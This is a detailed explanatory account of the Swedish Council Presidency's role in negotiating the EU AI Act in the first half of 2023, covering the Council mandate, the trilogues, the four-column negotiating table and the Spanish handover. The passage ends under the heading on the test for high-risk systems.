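# The Swedish Council Presidency and the EU AI Act, January to June 2023

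## What had the Council agreed before Sweden took over, and what could a Presidency change?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. Two institutions then had to agree on its wording: the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers amend and adopt laws. The member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, a role called the Presidency, which Sweden held from 1 January to 30 June 2023. When Sweden took over, the governments had already agreed on their version of the Act, but Parliament was still working on its own. Formal negotiations could not begin until Parliament finished.

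The Commission wanted one set of rules for AI in every sector, graded by risk. The Council later summarised the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules", in a text that CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, has republished. The legal news site JD Supra lists the four classes as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. A few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, would be illegal. Companies could sell high-risk systems only if they met requirements on matters such as data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems would carry disclosure duties, and minimal-risk systems would carry no new duties. Most of the obligations would therefore apply only to high-risk systems, and governments spent much of the next twenty months arguing about which systems should count as high-risk.

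### How the governments reached a common position

A draft law goes through three stages in the Council. National officials first examine it article by article in a working party, which for the AI Act was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (the Telecom Working Party). The member states' ambassadors to the EU then review the result in the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper), and finally ministers adopt the text. If ministers adopt it before Parliament has settled its own position, the text is called a general approach. It becomes the mandate, which sets the limits within which the Presidency may negotiate on the Council's behalf.

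Four countries chaired the Council's work on the AI Act before Sweden. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note from the ambassadors dated 25 November 2022 and numbered 14954/22, recounts that work. (Most Council papers on the Act have the same title, so only their numbers and dates tell them apart.) Portugal opened the discussion with meetings and workshops between April and June 2021. Slovenia then wrote a first partial compromise on Articles 1 to 7, which contain the definition of AI, the bans and the test for high-risk systems. Governments had sent their objections by letter. The register of Council papers in the Austrian Parliament's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021) includes a table of comments from 17 governments, Sweden's among them, in November 2021.

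France took over in January 2022 and redrafted the remaining articles, 8 to 85. Its progress report of 16 May 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022) is a good record of the work of chairing a working party. French officials scheduled eleven meetings between 11 January and 17 May, one of them jointly with experts on justice and home affairs, and brought a batch of redrafted articles to most of them. They also listed the issues they had not settled. Some governments still found the definition of AI ambiguous and too broad, and some feared that harmless systems would be classed as high-risk. A few wanted stricter limits on police use of AI, while others wanted looser ones.

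The Czech Presidency inherited those disputes in July 2022 and worked through them in four more drafts. It began with a paper of policy options, which the Telecom Working Party debated on 5 July, and used the answers to write the next draft. That draft narrowed the definition of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s*. In September the Czechs changed their approach to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many purposes. According to Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), developers of such systems would no longer face selected requirements directly, and the Commission would work out later how the requirements should apply. Open Future found those provisions unchanged in the position the governments adopted.

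On 18 November 2022 the ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final Czech text to ministers unchanged. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* treated that vote as the Council's adoption. This was legally premature but a fair description of the politics, because ministers had little left to do. The telecommunications ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December, and the Austrian register lists the adopted version as document 15698/22. The Council of the EU (2024) later recorded the ministers' vote as unanimous too. The treaties require only a qualified majority of governments for a law of this kind, so the Czechs had gathered more support than they needed.

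The agreement was unanimous, but Germany attached a statement to the minutes, which the Council of the EU (2022) circulated with the ambassadors' note. The German government supported the text but saw "some need for improvements". It pointed to written comments it had sent on 8 November and trusted that the coming negotiations would take them into account. Whoever chaired those negotiations would therefore face at least one large member state hoping to reopen points it had lost.

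### The direction of the December 2022 text

The governments asked less of companies than the Commission's proposal did and gave state authorities more freedom. They narrowed the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods. They removed systems from the high-risk class if their output is "purely accessory" to a decision. They also struck three uses from the high-risk list (deep-fake detection by police, crime analytics and checks on travel documents) and added two (critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance). They excluded national security, defence and military purposes from the Act and gave police more flexibility, including in the use of live biometric identification. They left the detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later implementing act, a measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of national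 governments.

Some of the governments' changes made the draft stricter. They extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, required certain public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use, and let anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. Observers outside the Council nonetheless saw a loosening, though they emphasised different changes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) called the result broadly more business-friendly. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), writing in the digital-rights group CDT Europe's *CDT Europe’s AI Bulletin*, focused on the police and migration authorities, which would no longer have to register their high-risk systems in the public EU database. They added that police could also, in exceptional circumstances, use a high-risk system that had not gone through the usual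 checks, without asking a judge.

Both readings are accurate, and together they explain why the text was hard to change. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech minister who chaired the December meeting, spoke of a "delicate balance" in the Council of the EU's press release (2022). The French list of disputes from May supports that description, even though a minister praising a deal can be expected to talk like that. Governments that wanted opposite things on policing had ended up supporting the same text, and a change to please one of them risked losing another's support.

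### What a Presidency may do alone

A Presidency controls procedure far more than substance, but the French and Czech terms show how much procedure covers. The chair decides when officials meet and what they discuss, asks governments for written comments, circulates papers, brings in experts from other ministries, and drafts the text. Drafting gives the chair influence because governments react to the wording in front of them. Convention limits how far a country can exploit this. *Looking ahead to the Swedish Presidency of the Council of the EU*, from the consultancy Kekst CNC, describes the role as setting priorities and brokering compromises, in principle as an "honest and neutral broker".

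Once the Council has a general approach, the Presidency represents all the governments in trilogues, which are closed negotiating sessions between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It can explain the Council's text, test possible wording and ask governments where they could compromise, but it needs Coreper's approval before committing the Council to anything outside the mandate.

The later history of the AI Act gives two examples of that limit. In September 2023, under the Spanish Presidency, a Council of the EU note proposed a "revised mandate" on three topics. One was the classification of high-risk systems, where the proposal combined elements of the Council's and Parliament's approaches. In November, another note from the Council of the EU (2023) presented more compromises to the governments before a trilogue and left other topics, including fines and governance, for the ambassadors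 to prepare on 1 December. The proposals still built on the general approach agreed under the Czech Presidency almost a year earlier, on 6 December 2022.

Coreper has the same control at the end of a negotiation. In late 2022, according to the summary record of the Council of the EU (2022), its ambassadors endorsed a finished compromise on carbon dioxide standards for new cars and then mandated the Presidency to inform Parliament.

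Sweden could therefore have asked the ambassadors for a different mandate at any point in its term, but it had little reason to do so early. Governments make concessions to get something in return, and until Parliament voted, no one could be certain what it would demand or give up. A request in January or February would also have reopened a bargain that all the governments had just accepted, and invited Germany and others to raise their unresolved concerns. This is an inference from how the procedure works, but it fits Spain's later approach of seeking new negotiating limits topic by topic once both sides' positions were known.

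### Waiting for Parliament

An EU law of this type passes only when Parliament and the Council adopt the same text. In a trilogue, negotiators look for a compromise between the two institutions' positions, but in December 2022 only the Council had one. When it announced its general approach, the Council said that trilogues could start once Parliament had adopted its own position.

In Parliament, two committees, one for the internal market and one for civil liberties, shared the lead, and three more had a formal say. Each lead committee had its own rapporteur, the member who steers a draft law through Parliament. The two rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and they had published a draft report in April 2022. When the ambassadors wrote their note in November, the two committees were due to vote in the first quarter of 2023.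 In *Swedish Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, the law firm Bird & Bird also expected Parliament to vote by the end of March.

On that timetable Sweden would have had about three months for trilogues. A Presidency can get a fair amount done in that time, as Sweden did on the revision of Eurodac, the EU's database of biometric data on asylum seekers and other foreign nationals. Coreper had adopted the Council's mandate on Eurodac in June 2022, and Parliament's committee followed on 12 December. The Council of the EU (2023) counted three Eurodac trilogues under Sweden by the end of April 2023, with two more planned for June. But Parliament confirmed its position on the AI Act only on 14 June 2023, sixteen days before Sweden's term ended.

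In November 2022, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2022) joined a statement that urged Sweden not to rush the trilogues and to consider testing the proposed rules with real companies before finalising them. But European elections were due in 2024, and Table.Media's *Digital Agenda 2023* (2023) warned in the first week of January that time was running out for controversial laws that still needed long negotiations.

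### What Sweden promised

Sweden was due to present its plans to the telecommunications ministers at the meeting where they adopted the general approach. The Council of the EU's press briefing *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)* (2022) lists them last on the agenda. In its written work programme, the Swedish Presidency of the Council of the EU (2023) gave AI one short paragraph under telecommunications. It presented AI as a way to make Europe more innovative, competitive and secure, among other things, and described uniform rules for the internal market as part of that effort. It undertook to open negotiations with Parliament and advance them "as far as possible".

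The Swedish government used nearly the same formula for the planned European digital identity wallet and for the Data Act, a law on access to data. It went further on a partnership agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, saying it would strive to conclude the talks. For the AI Act it named no date for a deal and proposed no change to the Council's text. The war in Ukraine, competitiveness, energy and the rule of law filled the opening pages, and Table.Media observed that digital policy was not at the forefront. Sweden had good reason not to promise more on the AI Act, because it could not start negotiations until the European Parliament had voted.

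## What did the Swedish Presidency do on the AI Act between January and June 2023?

Sweden handed on the Council's mandate for the AI Act unchanged. Throughout its term, the mandate was the general approach that ministers had adopted on 6 December 2022 under the Czech Presidency. In November 2023, the Spanish Presidency told the ambassadors in Council note 15688/23 that Coreper had revised the mandate on 14 July, 19 September and 20 October 2023. The first of these revisions came two weeks after Sweden's term ended.

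The Austrian Parliament's register of Council papers supports this. Its list for the AI Act contains thirteen Presidency compromise texts from 2022 and six notes preparing trilogues from the second half of 2023, but neither kind of paper between 6 December 2022 and 7 July 2023. The list is incomplete, since a discussion paper of 29 June 2023 appears only in a separate entry, the Austrian Parliament's *Preparatory discussion ahead of 2nd trilogue on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Sweden could also have circulated informal working papers that were never listed. It could not have changed the mandate through them, because a revision needs Coreper's approval and Spain would have had to include it in its November count.

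### Pressure to reopen the text

In January, Agence Europe named AI first among Sweden's digital priorities (*AI, digital identity wallet and data at heart of Swedish EU Council*, 2023). But Parliament's committees did not hold their planned vote in the first quarter. Parliament's main political groups reached a deal on how to handle the text only at the end of April. Parliament did not adopt its position until 14 June, so Sweden could not negotiate with it for the first five and a half months of its term.

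OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large general-purpose model, on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. The Council's text left the detailed rules for such models to a later measure. Members of Parliament spent the spring of 2023 writing their own rules for these models, and their negotiators wanted the governments to reconsider their position.

On 4 May, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said publicly that he expected the governments to hold their own discussion of general-purpose AI (Table.Media, *AI rapporteur*, 2023). He said that the previous autumn the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, but that "the reality has changed since the fall". He guessed that quite a few governments agreed with him. His remarks are good evidence of what Parliament wanted but weaker evidence of what governments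 thought, because he was about to ask the Council to accept Parliament's rules, and Table.Media's report names no government that had changed its mind.

Sweden does not appear to have put that discussion on a formal agenda in May or June. Seven agendas of the Telecom Working Party, for meetings between 8 May and 22 June, contain no item on the AI Act. The agendas do not cover January to April, and because they are provisional, officials could have raised the Act under "any other business". But national governments would have needed to prepare for a debate on whether to change the Council's approach to general-purpose AI, and would normally expect it to be announced.

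### The files that took the time

The same agendas show that the officials spent time on the Data Act. On 8 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2023), they discussed the state of that law, prepared the June meeting of telecommunications ministers and heard from the Commission about a coming EU-US summit. The Council of the EU's agenda for 13 June included preparations for a trilogue on the Data Act, and the law was on the agenda again for 19 June. Negotiators reached a deal on it on 27 June, three days before Sweden's term ended.

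Digital identity was on the agenda at two more meetings. According to the Council of the EU, the Presidency was due to report on 31 May on a trilogue held on 23 May. On 22 June, as the Council had announced, officials prepared for the next trilogue. The rest of the 31 May agenda was mostly for the Interoperable Europe Act, a proposal to make the digital systems of public administrations work together across borders. Sweden had written a second compromise text for it and set aside time before and after lunch to go through it. France and Czechia had done the same kind of drafting on the AI Act a year earlier.

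Sweden was also drafting in other working parties. On 8 June it circulated a new compromise on the proposed law against online child sexual abuse material, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a digest from the German internet industry association eco. The draft included a statement that the law should not weaken end-to-end encryption, and it extended detection duties to audio messages. The governments still had to agree on a position on this law and on the Interoperable Europe Act before they could negotiate. They had agreed on their AI Act position in December. With limited meeting time, the Presidency had an obvious reason to focus on laws that still needed a Council text or were already in trilogues, though no Swedish document gives this reason.

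The working party dealt with artificial intelligence only in other contexts. According to the Council of the EU, officials were due to coordinate their position on 23 May on a planned treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting the treaty, and the working party returned to it on 19 June. The officials also met in Stockholm on 15 and 16 June, the two days after the first AI Act trilogue. The only topic the Council of the EU listed for that meeting was the prospects of innovative and technology-driven companies, with a focus on connectivity, AI and data.

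The telecommunications ministers met on 2 June, and the AI Act was not among the laws on their agenda either. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2023) show that they took note of progress reports on three proposals: the Interoperable Europe Act, the Gigabit Infrastructure Act on cheaper roll-out of fast networks, and the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of connected products. Sweden then updated them on negotiations over the Data Act, digital identity and the ePrivacy Regulation, a 2017 proposal on confidential communications. The AI Act was probably absent because there were no negotiations to report on yet.

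Two short items under "any other business" did concern AI. Denmark presented practices and initiatives on the use of AI, and several governments described how they were handling the concerns it raised. This exchange is the closest thing in the May and June documents to the debate Tudorache had predicted. But Denmark had asked for the item, the exchange was short, and neither general-purpose AI nor the Council's mandate appears in the minutes.

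The other item was Sweden's report on a conference it hosted in Gothenburg on 2 and 3 May, on sustainable AI and the use of AI for sustainability. Sweden told ministers the conclusion was that developers should bear in mind the environmental, social and legal consequences of AI systems, which did not commit anyone to changing the Act.

Sweden also hosted a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the two sides to coordinate policy, in Luleå on 30 and 31 May. The EU and the United States announced there that they would commit to a voluntary code of conduct on AI, according to an issue of eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, promised a draft within weeks. Ceraulo and Reis explain that the Commission saw such voluntary standards as a way to bridge the gap until legislation took effect. The standards were a response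 to the same worries about generative AI that had put pressure on the Council's text, but they were outside the legislative procedure and did not change that text.

### Parliament's vote and the first trilogue on 14 June

The institutions set the date of the first trilogue before Parliament had adopted its position. In the week of 5 June, eco reported that talks would open immediately after the plenary vote on 14 June, provided that Parliament adopted its text. Two more trilogues were already scheduled for 18 July and 26 September, when Spain would have taken over the presidency from Sweden. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that Spain would aim for a deal in October if possible.

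The condition about Parliament's vote might not have been met. Under their April deal, the main groups could not propose rival amendments, although the centre-right European People's Party had some leeway on remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance. In early June the other groups accused it of abusing this leeway. The social democrats, the liberals and the Greens then considered themselves free to support amendments from outside the deal, including one for a full ban on remote biometric identification. Members had tabled 36 additional amendments before the plenary session.

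Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The large majority strengthened Benifei and Tudorache's negotiating position. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported no changes from the version that the two lead committees had approved, so the text Sweden received on 14 June was already known.

The trilogue began immediately after the vote. The fullest official account is a single sentence in a note that Spain prepared in July (Council document 11320/1/23). According to the note, all three institutions outlined their priorities and gave the "technical level", meaning their officials and advisers, a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal. Spain's November note repeats this almost word for word. Neither note lists the priorities, so what Sweden put forward on the governments' behalf is not on the public record.

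"Mandate" here means the negotiators' permission for their staff to start drafting compromise wording on any part of the Act. In the Council, the word usually means the limits that governments set for the Presidency, and the negotiators did not widen those.

Outside observers did not consider the meeting a real negotiation. Ceraulo and Reis called it a "handshake" meeting. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), published five days later, put the July session in its headline and mentioned the Swedish one in passing. Parliament's rapporteur, Brando Benifei, seems to have seen it in much the same way. At a conference in Brussels on 21 June, he confirmed that the first political negotiations between Parliament and the Council would take place on 18 July, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial*.

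That is a fair judgement of the substance, since no one reports any agreement on the text. The session still mattered in practice because it allowed officials to start work in June. If the institutions had waited for Spain to hold the opening meeting on 18 July, that meeting would probably have had no draft articles to discuss.

### What Sweden told the other governments

The other 26 governments depended on Sweden for an official report of the trilogue, which they received on 23 June, nine days after the meeting. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023) covers the report in one sentence: the Presidency "debriefed on the trilogue which took place on 14 June 2023". The ambassadors then prepared the final trilogue on the Data Act.

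In the same record, the Council's secretariat noted each decision on a mandate. The ambassadors agreed on a revised mandate for the European Media Freedom Act on 21 June and a mandate for a law to support ammunition production on 23 June. For the AI Act, the record contains a report from the chair but no decision, which suggests that the ambassadors did not decide on its mandate in the period the record covers.

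The only account of what the governments took from the first trilogue comes from an Irish minister. On 29 June the minister told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that the meeting had already shown that some issues, such as the definition of AI, would be harder to resolve than others. This account is presumably second-hand, since Irish ministers and officials had no seat in the trilogue, but it is consistent with the two texts, which defined AI differently. The Council's narrower definition was tied to particular methods of building a system. The European Parliament had followed the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and covered machine-based systems that operate with varying degrees of autonomy. The choice between the definitions would decide how much software fell under the Act.

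The minister also said that Irish officials were still examining Parliament's text and consulting interested parties to refine Ireland's position. If other governments were at the same stage, Sweden could hardly have obtained concessions from them before its term ended the next day. Ireland nonetheless saw all sides as willing to finish by the end of 2023 or very early in 2024.

### The handover to Spain

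The drafting began around the change of Presidency. In its July note, Spain reported two technical meetings and "some informal contacts" since 14 June but gave no dates, so one or both meetings may have taken place in the last sixteen days of Sweden's Presidency. The officials began with less controversial matters, such as the duties of companies that develop high-risk systems. Spain presented the results to the governments, so it is impossible to say how much of the wording came from Swedish officials.

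On 29 June, two days before Spain took over the Council Presidency from Sweden, it sent the governments a paper of options for the Telecom Working Party to discuss on 5 July. Incoming and outgoing Presidencies routinely overlap in this way because officials need time to consult their ministries. Spain therefore wrote the first known paper of 2023 in which governments were asked how far they might move on the AI Act, while Sweden still held the Presidency.

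The paper covered four disputes: the definition of AI, the test for classifying a system as high-risk, the list of high-risk uses, and Parliament's demand that organisations assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, Spain offered the governments three options on the definition: keep the Council's wording, move towards Parliament's, or wait for guidance from the OECD. On the classification test, they could keep their own approach, accept Parliament's, or look for common ground in binding criteria that companies would apply to their own systems.

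The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, adds some smaller questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter 33*, drawing on Luca Bertuzzi's reporting for the news site Euractiv. Spain asked whether the Act was the right place to deal with democracy, the rule of law and sustainability. It also asked whether to adopt Parliament's word "deployer" for the organisation that uses a system, to avoid confusion with the Council's term "user".

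In their replies, the governments were still attached to the December text. Ceraulo and Reis reported in July that a majority defended the Council's test for high-risk systems, though some were interested in a modified version of Parliament's. On the definition, Spain itself worried that Parliament's wording was too broad, and other governments wanted to keep the Council's. A growing number preferred to wait until September, when they hoped to know more about the OECD's plans. The four disputes did not include general-purpose AI, on which Tudorache had expected the governments to change their position.

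After an all-day meeting of the working party on 5 July, Spain narrowed its first request to two topics, support for innovation (including supervised test environments for new AI systems) and the fundamental rights assessment. Spain admitted in its note to the ambassadors that "a very short time frame" had left it without concrete compromise wording on either topic, and asked them only how flexible they could be. The ambassadors answered on 14 July, changing the Council's mandate for the first time since December.

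## How does the four-column document work, and what did it first settle?

The ambassadors made their decision of 14 July 2023 with a four-column document in front of them, a table EU negotiators use to compare their texts and record what they have agreed. The first column contains the Commission's proposal, the second Parliament's position, the third the Council's and the fourth a draft agreement. According to *Transparency and Trilogues*, the secretariats of the three institutions draw up the table together and fill it in as the talks advance. It is the only jointly written record of a trilogue's progress.

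The fourth column can contain text that has not been agreed. The Court of Justice of the EU, in a case about two tables that Parliament had released without that column, described its contents as provisional compromise text or preliminary positions of the Presidency. The European Ombudsman examined six tables that the Council had prepared for trilogues and found that parts of the fourth column contained the Council's negotiating strategy, including its red lines and possible concessions. The Council had blacked out those parts.

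Spain kept its own proposals for the AI Act separate from the text that officials had worked out with Parliament. In July that text was in the fourth column, headed "Draft Agreement". In October Spain wanted governments to consider its proposals on one topic, and Council of the EU note 13921/23 shows them in a column headed "Presidency". By 24 November the Council was using a five-column table, with one column for the Presidency's proposals.

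### Rows and colours

The table attached to Council of the EU note 11320/1/23 REV 1, of 10 July, divides the Act into numbered rows, usually one for each heading, paragraph or list item. Where Parliament or the Council added something, the new row has a letter after its number, so the other numbers stay the same. The Council's rules on testing AI in real-world conditions, which the Commission had not proposed, run from row 541b to 541aa. Bold italics mark additions to the Commission's text and strikethrough marks deletions. Some entries in the fourth column have a "Text Origin" label identifying the institution whose wording the officials used.

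A green row means that officials from both sides have provisionally agreed on the wording. Yellow means the same, except that Parliament still has to make final checks. Wording in square brackets or red depends on a larger political question, such as who will enforce the Act, how it will treat general-purpose AI or what exceptions the police will get. Article 47, on emergency exemptions from the usual checks, was red throughout because Parliament wanted a judge to authorise the exemptions and the Council did not.

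Even a green row was only an agreement between officials, and the politicians still had to confirm it in a trilogue.

### Article 16 as an example

Article 16 lists the duties of providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed. Four of its rows show the main ways officials filled the fourth column.

| Row | Commission | Parliament | Council | Draft agreement | Colour |
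|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | Draw up the technical documentation | Draw it up and keep it | Keep the documentation listed in Article 18 | Draw it up and keep it | Yellow |
| 312 | Keep automatic logs that are under the provider's control | Keep those needed to ensure and demonstrate compliance | Keep them as Article 20 describes | The Council's wording | Green |
| 313a | Nothing | Draw up an EU declaration of conformity | Nothing | Parliament's wording | Green |
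| 318 | Demonstrate conformity if a national competent authority asks | Do so if a national supervisory authority gives reasons for asking | Same as the Commission | A reasoned request, with "supervisory" in brackets | Yellow |

In row 311 the officials combined the duties to draw up and to keep the documentation, but put the references to Articles 11 and 18 in brackets. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, separates the two duties. Under Article 16 providers must keep the documentation, as the Council had wanted, while the duty to draw it up is in Article 11.

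Parliament's addition in row 313a changed little, because Article 48 of the Commission's proposal already required providers to draw up a declaration of conformity, in which they take responsibility for their system's compliance with the Act. The addition mainly gave providers a more complete list of their duties in one place.

Row 318 had to wait for a decision on governance. Parliament wanted a single supervisory authority to take the lead in each country, and officials could not settle the word "supervisory" in Article 16 until politicians had decided this. The final Act instead has a "national competent authority" make the request, but it keeps Parliament's requirement that the authority give reasons.

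### The first package

By 10 July officials had three blocks of articles ready for the politicians to confirm. Articles 16 to 27, except 23a and 24, cover the duties of providers, users and other parties. Articles 30 to 39 cover notified bodies, which check certain products before sale, and the national authorities that appoint them. Articles 40 to 50, except 47, cover standards, conformity checks, certificates and registration.

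These blocks fill 92 pages of the table, which is a lot for two technical meetings, but much of the text needed no negotiation. Article 46, on what notified bodies must report, is almost identical in all four columns, and so are many of the rows on quality management.

Where the texts differed, the officials sometimes compromised. The Commission and the Council wanted certificates to be valid for up to five years, while Parliament wanted a limit of four. The draft allowed up to five years for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and up to four for the uses on the Act's own high-risk list. The final Act has the same rule.

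Spain considered all the green and yellow wording to be within the general approach, even the rows taken from Parliament, so it asked the ambassadors only to confirm that wording.

The colours make the package look more finished than it was. In October, Agence Europe's *More and more technical meetings to try to make progress* reported that negotiators still had to discuss details of the providers' duties and the notifying authorities. Some of the articles agreed in July and October were still yellow or partly in brackets when officials prepared the last trilogue, according to the Council of the EU's November note.

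### Was there a table under Sweden?

A version of the table existed before Sweden's term ended. In July, Vranken (2023), in *Trilogue AI Act*, asked Parliament on behalf of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory for the latest four-column document. Parliament replied that the document, dated 23 June, was on the website of its internal market committee. By then Spain had sent governments its own table, in a note that the Council of the EU first produced on 7 July and revised three days later.

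The June version probably contained no draft agreement. In *Three column AI Act*, a letter that Parliament registered on 22 June, Schmalenberger (2023) requested the negotiating text and described it as a three-column document "at this stage". Parliament also kept the table in a folder called "Mandate", which would suit a comparison of opening positions. This evidence is weak, since Schmalenberger was writing from outside the negotiations and a folder name proves little. But no document has been found that dates any of the compromise wording to June or identifies who wrote it, so there is no basis for crediting it to Sweden.

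The Council's own column was older. France's redraft of Articles 16 to 29 dates from 3 February 2022, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Documents*, a copy of a collection by the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner.

### Sandboxes at the July trilogue

The trilogue of 18 July was to confirm the first package and then take up support for innovation and the fundamental rights impact assessment, the two topics on which Spain had asked governments for flexibility. Spain planned to agree on the main principles with Parliament and then leave the drafting to officials.

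The main innovation measure was the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. Parliament wanted to require every member state to set up at least one. The Council's text made this optional for national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, eight countries supported the voluntary version and some others preferred Parliament's. Spain asked the governments whether they could accept an obligation if countries were allowed to share a sandbox or join one run by the Commission or the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy regulator.

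Parliament also wanted to reward companies for taking part. If a system met the requirements tested in the sandbox, authorities would presume that it complied with them when it left. The Council's text had no such rule, and Spain worried that authorities could lose control of the compliance process and that the rule could harm competition. Spain still asked governments whether they could accept the presumption if the provider had to include the sandbox's exit report in its declaration of conformity. Authorities and notified bodies would then take the report into account.

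The negotiators reached a compromise on most of the innovation chapter in July, as the Council of the EU recorded in September, but the drafting took longer. CDT (2023) reported that the institutions had announced as many as 13 technical meetings for the summer, and by 25 September they had held ten. By then, Articles 53 to 55 were ready for confirmation, except those on real-world testing.

Article 57 of the final Act makes sandboxes compulsory, as Parliament had wanted. It also lets a country set one up jointly with others or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage, as Spain had requested. Authorities and notified bodies must take the exit report "positively into account", which is weaker than the presumption of conformity Parliament had sought. A company that has been through a sandbox can therefore expect a quicker check but not an exemption.

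### Testing outside the sandbox

The Council wanted to add rules on real-world testing. Its Articles 54a and 54b would let providers test high-risk systems on people outside a sandbox, before the systems went on sale. A provider would submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and could start if the authority did not object within 30 days. The test could last up to twelve months, and participants would have to give informed consent. The police could test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test did not harm the person concerned.

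Neither the Commission nor Parliament had such a provision. In July Spain asked the governments whether they would accept more control by national authorities and stricter protection of personal data in return for keeping it. The trilogue did not settle the matter, and in October Spain proposed specific safeguards to the ambassadors, which the Council of the EU set out beside the original text. The authority would have to approve a test, though silence for 45 days would count as approval. The basic time limit would fall to six months, with one six-month extension. Participants could demand that their data be deleted, and inspectors could make unannounced visits.

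The ambassadors gave Spain a revised mandate on this topic on 20 October, but Parliament had still not accepted the idea a month later. Spain then added another safeguard, under which the provider would have to delete the data after the police tested a system without consent.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced that negotiators had reached an overall deal in December after three days of talks. Article 60 of the final Act permits real-world testing on terms close to Spain's October proposal. The authority must approve the test, but if it does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The Council therefore secured real-world testing, but with tighter conditions for providers than the governments had first drafted.

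Testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions came up again in 2026, when the EU negotiated amendments to the Act. The Council of the EU (2026) used another four-column table for those talks, again with agreed rows in green, and presented a revised version of a new Article 60a on such testing.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Only Parliament wanted to require a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under its Article 29a, the assessment would cover the system's purpose, the groups it was likely to affect, the risks to marginalised people, the harm to the environment and a plan for dealing with the harms identified. The requirement would apply to both private companies and public bodies, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. Parliament also wanted a six-week consultation with authorities and representatives of the people affected.

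Spain told the governments that it was prepared to include the duty as part of a wider compromise, but in a much smaller form:

- Only public bodies would have to carry out the assessment.
- They could leave out anything already covered by another legal duty, such as a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.
- They would check that the provider had met its own obligations and then concentrate on the remaining risks.
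- The consultation would be voluntary or disappear altogether.

Spain's later notes record no agreement on the assessment in July, and the issue was still unresolved in late November. By then Spain was telling the ambassadors that some form of it was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament. It offered a "light version", in the words of the Council of the EU's November note. This would also cover private companies that provided services of general interest, and would replace the consultation with a notice to the market surveillance authority on a standard template.

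Article 27 of the final Act follows that proposal closely. It covers public bodies and private entities that provide public services, requires them to notify the authority of the results, and lets them build on an existing data protection assessment. It omits Parliament's compulsory consultation and environmental assessment. The negotiators went further than Spain had offered in one respect, by also applying the duty to organisations that use AI to judge a person's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, whether or not they provide a public service.

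## How did the Council's opening position fare in the final law?

The Council kept much of its December 2022 text on policing, but the negotiators replaced almost all of its approach to general-purpose AI. The final law's definition of AI and its test for high-risk systems fall between the Council's version and Parliament's. All four disputes were still open at the end of summer 2023, and Spain needed new authority from the ambassadors to settle most of them.

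### What the ambassadors authorised

After July, the ambassadors next changed the mandate on 29 September 2023. Spain gave the date as 19 September in its November note, but that must be an error, because national officials were still discussing the proposals in the Telecom Working Party on 20 September. On 25 September, Spain asked the ambassadors, in a Council of the EU note, to decide on the 29th. In October, Spain had given the date as 29 September.

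The September decision covered the test for high-risk systems and the list of high-risk uses. For the meeting on 20 October, Spain requested a firm decision only on real-world testing. According to the Council of the EU, it wanted "early feedback" on "landing zones" (outlines of a possible compromise without legal wording) for foundation models and police use of biometrics. Spain did not send the ambassadors text on those two subjects until 24 and 28 November, and the final trilogue opened on 6 December.

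### The definition of AI

The governments' definition required an AI system to infer how to reach its objectives, and tied it to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods. Parliament's definition was broader and required neither inference nor any particular method. An ordinary program that follows fixed rules could arguably have met it, which worried the governments.

Article 3(1) of the final Act builds on Parliament's definition of AI as a machine-based system with varying autonomy, but adds that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". That phrase comes from the OECD, which revised its definition in November 2023. The governments that had wanted to wait for the OECD therefore got a narrower text than Parliament's without having to defend their own. Their list of methods moved to recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, as examples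 of techniques that make inference possible. The recital excludes from the definition systems that only execute rules written by people.

Spain did not include the definition among the twelve political topics it listed on 24 November for the final trilogue, according to the Council of the EU. Officials had probably nearly settled it by then, about two weeks after the OECD's revision.

### The test for high-risk systems

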